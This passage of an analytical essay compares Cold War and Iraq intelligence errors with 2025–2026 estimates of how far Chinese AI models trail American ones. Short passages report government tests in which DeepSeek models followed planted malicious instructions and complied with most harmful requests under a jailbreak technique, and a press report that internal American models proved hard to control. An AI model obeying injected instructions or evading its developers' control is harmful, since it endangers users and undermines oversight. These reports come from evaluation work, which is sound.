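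The article mainly proposes that the intelligence agencies give more attention to foreign technology and economics, which still get far fewer resources than traditional threats. It recommends turning a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a larger centre, and having the agencies brief Congress and the public each year on important technologies. It also recommends making it easier for analysts to talk to American companies. The agencies treat such conversations as foreign intelligence collection, so an analyst must get through a lengthy review before asking an engineer in California what a Chinese paper means.

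That last change would probably have helped most, since Clark and the analysts at SemiAnalysis had understood DeepSeek's work from public material. More spying could have helped establish how many chips DeepSeek had and what ties it had to the state, but it would have done little for officials who had not absorbed what the company had already published.

### The government's test of September 2025

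The United States government published its own measurements of DeepSeek's models eight months after the shock. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. The results are in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

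The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model also cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which weakened DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per finished task, because a model may need more tokens or more attempts.

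DeepSeek's models did worst on security. When evaluators planted malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working with, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. When the evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The evaluators also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

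Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's figures support a clear American lead over DeepSeek but are a poor guide to how long that lead was in months or years. A 20 per cent difference in solved tasks could represent a few months of progress or more than a year, depending on how fast scores on those tasks were rising. The evaluation also covered only one Chinese developer. The administration had an interest in the result, since it had ordered the work as part of a plan to secure American leadership. However, the open weights let other researchers check the findings about DeepSeek's models.

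Users had fewer reservations about DeepSeek's models than the secretary did. Downloads from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, and CAISI credited R1 with spreading the use of Chinese models.

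## Kimi K3 and the measured gap of 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the successor to V3. V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about level with an eight-month-old model on benchmarks the American government chose. Outsiders could download and run V4, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, and estimates of how far China trailed soon ranged from a few weeks to nine months.

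### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had tested R1 in 2025, ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed to using all nine before it knew the results. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. Another was a largely private set of the abstract puzzles known as ARC-AGI-2. A developer could not easily have trained a model on either. The table gives seven of the nine results from CAISI (2026), with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison.

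| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
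| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved fewer than half as many of the cybersecurity challenges. To combine such uneven results, CAISI used a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

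*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50 per cent chance of success. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the recorded successes and failures. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

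GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)).

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a task, not to the number of tasks solved. Where V4 has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about 61 per cent, and where V4 has 90 per cent, GPT-5.5 has about 99. On a benchmark split evenly between these two kinds of task, V4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 80 per cent, which is similar to their actual results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. If the benchmark contained only the easier tasks, the same difference in ability would separate them by nine points.

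CAISI converted V4's score into a lag by finding an American model with similar ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before V4. American models had therefore gained about 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. Chance errors in the testing are far too small to explain why DeepSeek's figures implied a lag of two months and CAISI's implied eight, and the choice of benchmarks is a much better explanation.

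### Objections to the method

CAISI weighted the five fields equally but used only one benchmark each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, so those two tests had a large influence on its overall score. CAISI also estimated the cybersecurity result from a sample of the tasks. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably weight the fields differently and find a much shorter lag.

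The benchmarks also changed between reports. In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released in June. It found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag had apparently shrunk from eight months to six. But this time CAISI left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest fields, which may explain some of the apparent progress. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 in cybersecurity, scored within two points of it in most other tests, and did slightly worse on PortBench.

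A single ability score also hides differences between fields. The formula assumes that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at every kind by the same amount, but V4's results in mathematics and cybersecurity don't fit that assumption well. The eight-month lag averages fields where V4 had nearly caught up with fields where it was much further behind.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised a different objection, that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The two used different benchmarks and scales, so their charts could disagree even if both had done honest work.

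The administration still had an interest in showing an American lead, but CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests it had set up the model properly. CAISI also reported a finding unfavourable to American companies, that V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Other researchers can repeat most of the tests, but not PortBench, because its tasks are kept private to prevent developers from training on them.

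CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap reflects V4's general ability better than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. DeepSeek could get a flattering result without falsifying anything by choosing which benchmarks to report. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### The shock of July 2026

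Moonshot had not seemed especially threatening eight months earlier. When CAISI tested its Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model was the best yet from a Chinese company, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It solved 56 per cent of tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, against 63 per cent for GPT-5 and 67 per cent for the older Opus 4. In its first month, users downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1.

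Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported K3's first rankings on Arena, a service where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

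According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. These forecasts were much closer than the two- or three-year lags people had described before R1.

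Gordon also reported that Moonshot said K3 substantially outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its own announcement, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 465*, the company wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails" Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. He works for Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but cybersecurity tests published soon afterwards gave his suspicion some support.

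Share prices fell on 17 July, though less sharply than after R1. The chipmaker TSMC lost 7 per cent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9. Nvidia was down only 1.2 per cent that afternoon. Chip shares had been falling before the announcement, so K3 was not the only cause. Z.ai had the largest reported loss, with its shares falling almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong. Investors there seem to have worried more about K3 taking a Chinese competitor's customers than about China's position against the United States.

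The release revived several policy disputes in Washington. Chow (2026) lists questions in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* about how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to spread American AI abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". Two weeks later, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that K3 had squeezed a year of unresolved argument into one news cycle.

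Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". As the article disclosed, his newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model was part of the evidence. The claim had some basis, since Opus 4.8 had been among the best models only weeks before K3 beat it on Arena. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, and a preference for one website design over another is weak evidence of how models compare on harder tasks that take them many hours.

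K3 also fell quickly in the rankings. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

### The joint cybersecurity tests

A week after K3's release, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint study of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the model's parameters, and the way it hosted K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run.

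ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The benchmark has 41 such flaws and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's computer. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference, because if K3's true success rate were above about 7 per cent, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41.

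The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated company had nobody defending it, so a real one would be harder to attack.

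The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. Customers get the versions with those filters on, so the comparison does not measure how much help a criminal could get from each model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an ordinary user might get more help with hacking from K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

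Before testing K3, AISI had estimated how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity. Clark reports that it found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On a set of 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On The Last Ones, which tests a long attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Long attacks require a model to combine many skills and stay on task, and the open models were further behind on these than on the individual skills.

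### Why the estimates differ

By October a much smaller figure had appeared in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. It cited a Bloomberg Intelligence report that put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent early in the year and 9 per cent in May. The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who thought Chinese models were two to three months behind.

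As with CAISI's 2025 results, a percentage alone does not give a lag in months, and it depends on which tests are chosen. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 3 points on a mathematics benchmark and by 34 points on PortBench. If many of the tests are easy, the average gap will be small even when one model is far more capable. The gap will also shrink as both models approach full marks.

In November reporters began to predict that the gap would grow. A new American rule, in force from 19 November, limited Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), suppliers need an export licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s. The website also cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to K3's development.

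*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing anonymous sources, says Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the new rule might delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

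A longer wait between models could produce such a lag by itself. Suppose each new Chinese model is three months behind at release. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With a new model every six months, the lag ranges from three to nine months and averages six, while with a new model every twelve months, it ranges from three to fifteen and averages nine. An estimate made in the week of a major Chinese release will therefore nearly always be low. However, several Chinese companies release models at different times, which keeps the national lag shorter than any one company's.

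The November forecasts also rely on sources with something to gain. Chinese companies that want Washington to relax the rule benefit from calling it harmful, as do officials who want to show that it works. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and said that a new design let the 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. If so, the company may need less computing power than the forecasts assumed.

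| Estimate | What it describes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, without abstract reasoning | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4 | 4–7 months |
| Chow, July 2026 | New models from Moonshot and Alibaba | Weeks |
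| Bloomberg Intelligence, by October 2026 | Performance of the best models | About 3% |
| Zhang, October 2026 | Chinese models in general | 2–3 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Future Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

Most of these estimates could be correct at the same time. K3 could be weeks behind at producing websites that people like and several months behind at hacking, and Chinese models could narrow the gap in September and fall further behind the following spring. But the figures for V4 conflict, because DeepSeek and CAISI both described the same model's general ability. Zhang's figure is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's unless he had particular tasks in mind.

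An official who asks how far behind China is therefore needs to specify the intended use. Someone defending a hospital's network should care about AISI's estimate and the best open-weight model that criminals can download. A company choosing a cheap model for customer service can ignore both and test the candidates on its own work.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, to make a small model perform more like a large one. American companies object when competitors distill their models, because the competitors gain some of the benefit of the companies' research without paying for it.

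The distillation accusations began with R1. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute quoted a 2025 House committee report that found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled OpenAI's models. The report also put the American lead at about three months, not the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. In February 2026, Google and Anthropic published accounts of distillation attempts against their own models. In April, the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

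After K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests such training would explain K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company collecting Fable's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but few of hacking.

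This explanation is plausible, but the test results fit others as well. Moonshot may have put less effort into its model's hacking ability, and K2 Thinking had also been weak at hacking. GLM-5.2 fits the explanation less well, because CAISI found it only about four months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six months overall. However, one of the Business Times' sources said that Z.ai's next model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

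That delay is stronger evidence that distillation matters, since a company that did not depend on it would lose little if it had to stop. Constantin (2026) says in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. The new chip rule also arrived at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

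Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Access to the chips would not by itself prove smuggling, because before the November rule Chinese companies could rent American chips located in other countries.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models after a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities taken from American models. They wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. The report makes 12 recommendations, including developing American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of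 Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The committees also rejected the assumption that Chinese models were safely six months behind, at least in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai had improved very quickly, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, against Mythos Preview's 57. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release as too dangerous five months before the September finding. The committees' example therefore implies a lag of about five months, which is hardly different from six. It was alarming because anyone could now download a model with abilities that Anthropic had withheld.

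DeepSeek answered the accusation about R1 in the later version of its R1 paper, writing that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages it collected contained them. The Chinese government's public response has been more general. Gordon reports that, the day after K3's release, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about its delayed model.

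The evidence that some Chinese companies distilled American models is fairly strong, but nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's ability came from distillation. K3 works equally well today either way, but the answer would change forecasts, because a company that learns mainly from a competitor's outputs has difficulty overtaking it and slows down when it loses access. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore want analysts to separate what Chinese companies can do on their own from what they get from the United States. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which the present gap does not show.

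### American models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates compare models that companies have released or offered to outside users. American companies also use stronger models internally, and in this respect the United States is the secretive side.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to some of Anthropic's internal data in October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

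Faster progress also changes what a lag in months means. At the earlier rate of 58 points a month, American models needed eight months to gain the 460 points that separated V4 from GPT-5.5. At twice that rate, they would need four. A Chinese model still 460 points behind would then appear to have halved its lag.

On 24 November Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. The companies had found these models hard to control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only.

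If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, the public gap will understate the real one. Suppose the best Chinese model on the market is six months behind the best American one, but the American company held its model for four months before release and the Chinese company held its model for only one. The Chinese company is then nine months behind in what it has built. If the American company does not release its next model at all, Chinese models will seem to catch up while the real gap grows.

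Chinese observers can test every American model on sale, follow release dates, and track how many chips and data centres the companies buy. METR's report gave them an estimate of Anthropic's pace, and the deletions showed them that the company considered the missing evidence useful to a competitor. They cannot tell from this public evidence how capable the internal models are or what the companies use them for.

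Axios's report is hard for them to use. The employees may have seen the models, but their accounts include no score to compare with K3's, and an AI company can profit from a reputation for having a powerful unreleased model. A Chinese analyst could underestimate the American lead by dismissing the report as marketing, or overestimate it by taking the most alarming account literally. A long gap between American releases would be ambiguous, because it could mean that a company was withholding a dangerous model or that it had failed to train a better one.

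## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its last column gives the time from the first mistaken forecast to the event or review that corrected it.

| Case | What outsiders could see | What the rival hid | Error | Who gained from it | What corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Calcium shipments, physics journals | Uranium supply, reactors | Underestimate | No American agency | Radioactive dust from the test | 3 years |
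| Bomber gap | Aircraft over Moscow | Production and plans | Overestimate | Air Force | U-2 photographs; the bombers did not appear | 3½ years |
| Missile gap | Missile tests, Sputnik | Production and launch sites | Overestimate | Air Force, Democrats, Khrushchev | Satellites, Penkovsky | Nearly 4 years |
| ICBM forecasts of the 1960s | Launchers under construction | Long-term plans | Underestimate | Nobody obvious | More launchers; a CIA review in 1976 | 12 years |
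| Soviet weapons replacement, 1974–86 | Tests and deployed weapons | Future production | Overestimate | Supporters of higher defence spending | Slow deployment; a CIA review in 1989 | 15 years |
| Soviet computer network | Published proposals | Disputes between ministries | Overestimate | Possibly computer researchers | The network did not appear | At least 5 years |
| DeepSeek | Models and papers | Chips and total spending | Underestimate | Nobody obvious | R1's release | 9 months |
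| Kimi K3 | Public rankings and tests | Chips, use of distillation | Disputed | Chinese companies if the gap looks small, American ones if it looks large | Nothing yet | – |

Every overestimate in the table helped someone, or could have, while none of the underestimates had an obvious American beneficiary. People with something to gain may therefore push estimates up more often than down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one can nearly always find someone whose budget grew after an overestimate. American computer scientists also dismissed the alarm about the Soviet network, even though they stood to gain from it.

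### How much secrecy explains

Bird and Bird list five factors behind the missile gap: Soviet secrecy, limited American collection, biased analysis, false Soviet announcements, and the real success of the missile tests. Secrecy alone cannot explain the error, because groups with the same evidence made different estimates. The Air Force's forecasts were far above the Army's and Navy's, and British analysts came closer to the truth than the Americans did. Secrecy allowed a wide range of estimates, and each group's assumptions and interests led it to a different one.

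Secrecy explains even less of Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's R1. The company had published its methods and an earlier model months beforehand, but most of the people who were surprised had not looked at them.

Better observation ended the bomber and missile gaps, but only when it covered what was in dispute. The U-2 photographs of 1956 could show existing bombers but not future ones, while the Corona satellites could detect missile sites long before they were finished. Even satellites could not make the five-year forecasts of the 1960s reliable, because those forecasts depended on launchers that nobody had started building.

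Openness would therefore have prevented only some of these errors. If the Soviet Union had let foreigners count its missiles in 1960, American belief in a missile gap would have ended at once, but a count in 1964 might have left American forecasts for 1970 just as low.

### Iraq in 1990 and 2002

American agencies first underestimated and later overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes under Saddam Hussein, which makes Iraq a useful check on the cases from the Cold War and AI. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had thought, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*,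 part of a presidential inquiry into the later overestimate.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also wrote that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons and up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

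The nuclear error was narrower than it seems. Between 1997 and 2002 the agencies changed their minds about whether Iraq had started work on a bomb, but hardly changed their estimate of how long the work would take. In October 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years, with some foreign help, to make the material for a bomb, and said they had no firm evidence that it had begun. In 2002 they thought a weapon unlikely before 2007 to 2009, again five to seven years away.

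The main reason was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraqi officials said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory almost nothing could disprove, since they read both confirming and contrary facts as support for it.

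Specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, so the agencies disagreed about this evidence as they had about Soviet missiles. They disagreed much less about whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. Jervis (2011) points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed it did. American analysts also resisted strong pressure from the administration to find a working alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda. If they had been writing to please their superiors, we would expect them to have given way on both subjects.

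Jervis thinks the fundamental cause was that the wrong answer was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and was obstructing inspectors. Analysts interpreted each new report in light of this history, often without realising how much of their confidence came from it rather than from the report. Jervis believes better analysis would have reached the same conclusion with less certainty. The WMD Commission was harsher. It accepted that suspicion of Iraq was reasonable but thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth.

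Jervis's defence is more convincing for October 2002 than for March 2003. Between those dates, United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or revived programmes, according to the specialist magazine Arms Control Today. They could not account for some of Iraq's old weapons, but they had found nothing at what was supposed to be a key biological weapons plant and had seen the disputed tubes in use as rocket parts. The American and British agencies did not reassess their conclusions.

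Analysts changed their minds in 1961, when satellites found few missile sites. Claims about Iraq were harder to check, because a chemical shell is far easier to hide than an ICBM complex and the inspectors had time to follow up only half of the leads that Britain gave them. Politics probably mattered too. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking hard at the evidence once they saw that their governments were committed to war. When a CIA officer questioned the reports of Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose invented story was behind most of the claims about mobile biological plants, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

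*Butler Reviewed* (2024), an essay on the British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence failure, compares the problem with the debate over Soviet missiles, when analysts also had to draw conclusions from a lack of evidence. It finds that intelligence officials were unsure but "not determined enough in their uncertainty". One remedy is to ask what a rival would have to be doing if the claim were true, and then look for signs of it. Roland Inlow did this for the supposed force of 500 Soviet missiles. Jervis suggests that similar questions about Iraq would have drawn attention to the lack of signs that it was buying other centrifuge parts or taking the safety measures that mobile biological plants would require.

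### Whether one error causes the next

Iraq seems to be a clear example of overcorrection, and several inquiries described it that way. The WMD Commission wrote that the "humbling discovery" of 1991 had a major influence on later estimates. Its co-chairman, Laurence Silberman, told reporters that the agencies had relied on assumptions from the Gulf War and had little new data, according to RFE/RL. In Britain, the Butler committee's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) found a tendency for assessments to be "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Blair unscathed despite 'flawed' intelligence*.

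Jervis agrees that analysts "overlearned" from 1991. People who have just made a painful mistake take care not to repeat it, which makes the opposite mistake more likely. He finds a second example in the dispute over the tubes. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld criticised the agencies for assuming that countries could not adapt goods they had ostensibly bought for another purpose. Analysts took the criticism seriously, and three years later they were quick to believe that Iraq would turn rocket tubes into centrifuges.

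If the shock of 1991 alone had been enough to produce an overestimate, it should have done so within a year or two. Yet through the mid-1990s the agencies continued to judge that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, argued that the unclassified American assessments were fairly reasonable until they changed suddenly with the October 2002 estimate. It found that the earlier assessments were generally accurate about Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overstated its chemical and biological weapons.

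Jervis's account explains the delay better than political pressure does. Curveball's reports began to arrive in 2000 and the mistaken analysis of the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure on the agencies. Most likely, the events of 1991 led the agencies to lower their standard of proof, and they went wrong later, when they received bad evidence that met it.

British experience suggests that analysts can avoid overcorrecting. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a later and broader investigation, quotes the Butler committee's comparison of British assessments from the 1990s. The committee praised the nuclear assessments, which identified past mistakes, explained the reasons for them and considered alternative explanations. It found the chemical and biological assessments less complete and inclined towards the worst case. So the analysts remained balanced about nuclear weapons,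 the subject of the greatest surprise in 1991. The comparison is not quite fair, since chemical and biological programmes can use ordinary industrial equipment and are harder to judge. But it suggests that writing down why the last estimate failed offers some protection against the opposite error.

The Cold War gives the idea only modest support. American estimates were too high for the German bomb, too low for the Soviet bomb, too high for bombers and then for missiles, too low for the ICBMs of the 1960s, and too high for the weapons of 1974 to 1986. The error changed direction in four of the five steps from one case to the next. Six tosses of a fair coin would switch between heads and tails at least four times about 19 per cent of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance.

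The one step without a reversal came in late 1957, when the agencies cut their bomber forecast in November and introduced the figure of 500 missiles a month later. They had learned that the Soviets were not building many Bisons, but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force as soon as possible. Errors also lasted a decade or more in the same direction, and the reversals came after an error had become embarrassing. The clearest link between errors is the one CIA reviewers traced in 1989 from the low missile forecasts of the 1960s to the high ones that followed.

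The last error is therefore a reason to check the assumptions behind a new estimate, but a poor reason to change the estimate itself. Eric Schmidt showed the danger of overcorrecting in 2024, when he went from one error about China to the opposite one.

### When closed states bluff and when they hide

A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it exists. An unfinished weapon gives no protection, and news of it may bring sanctions or an attack, or lead the enemy to speed up its own programme. A state therefore has good reason to hide a project until it works. Stalin wanted to keep even the first successful test secret, for fear of spurring the Americans on. Iraq hid its nuclear work before 1991, and Khrushchev hid the missiles he was sending to Cuba in 1962. States also hide weapons that they have promised not to have. Jervis notes that for years the West did not know that the Soviet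 Union was still developing biological weapons after signing a treaty banning them.

Exaggeration suits a state that is weak, wants to look strong now, and can stop its rivals from checking. The Soviet Union met all three conditions in 1959, when Khrushchev boasted about missile production. But a rival may believe the bluff and arm in response. The Soviet Union ended up further behind the United States in ICBMs than before.

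According to the post-war studies that Jervis cites, Saddam wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, so he had to show that he had disarmed. But he also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to think that he might still have banned weapons, and he never resolved the contradiction. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack, because it already had the military presence in the region that he thought it wanted. Jervis observes that many intelligence failures are two-sided in this way, with one government failing to predict another's actions because it does not realise how badly the other has misread the situation.

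Iraq concealed some things out of fear or because of sanctions, not as a strategy. Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Saddam worried that unlimited inspections would help the Americans find and kill him. Iraqi buyers used front companies even for legitimate goods because sanctions restricted those too.

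Concealment is weak evidence of a weapon when a state would have hidden things anyway. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has banned weapons. If Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95 per cent of the time with weapons and 80 per cent of the time without them, obstruction should raise the analyst's estimate to only 54 per cent. Analysts in 2002 treated obstruction as much stronger evidence than this, because they could not think of a reason for Iraq to behave as it did if it had no weapons.

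AI companies have different incentives from those of Khrushchev or Saddam. They need customers, so they usually announce a good model as soon as they can sell it. A company that publishes its model cannot exaggerate the model's abilities for long, because outsiders will test it within days. It can more easily mislead people about its costs, its chips or any model it has not released. Chinese companies have a particular reason to keep quiet about their chips, since disclosure might lead Washington to close the route they used to get them.

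### Limits of the evidence

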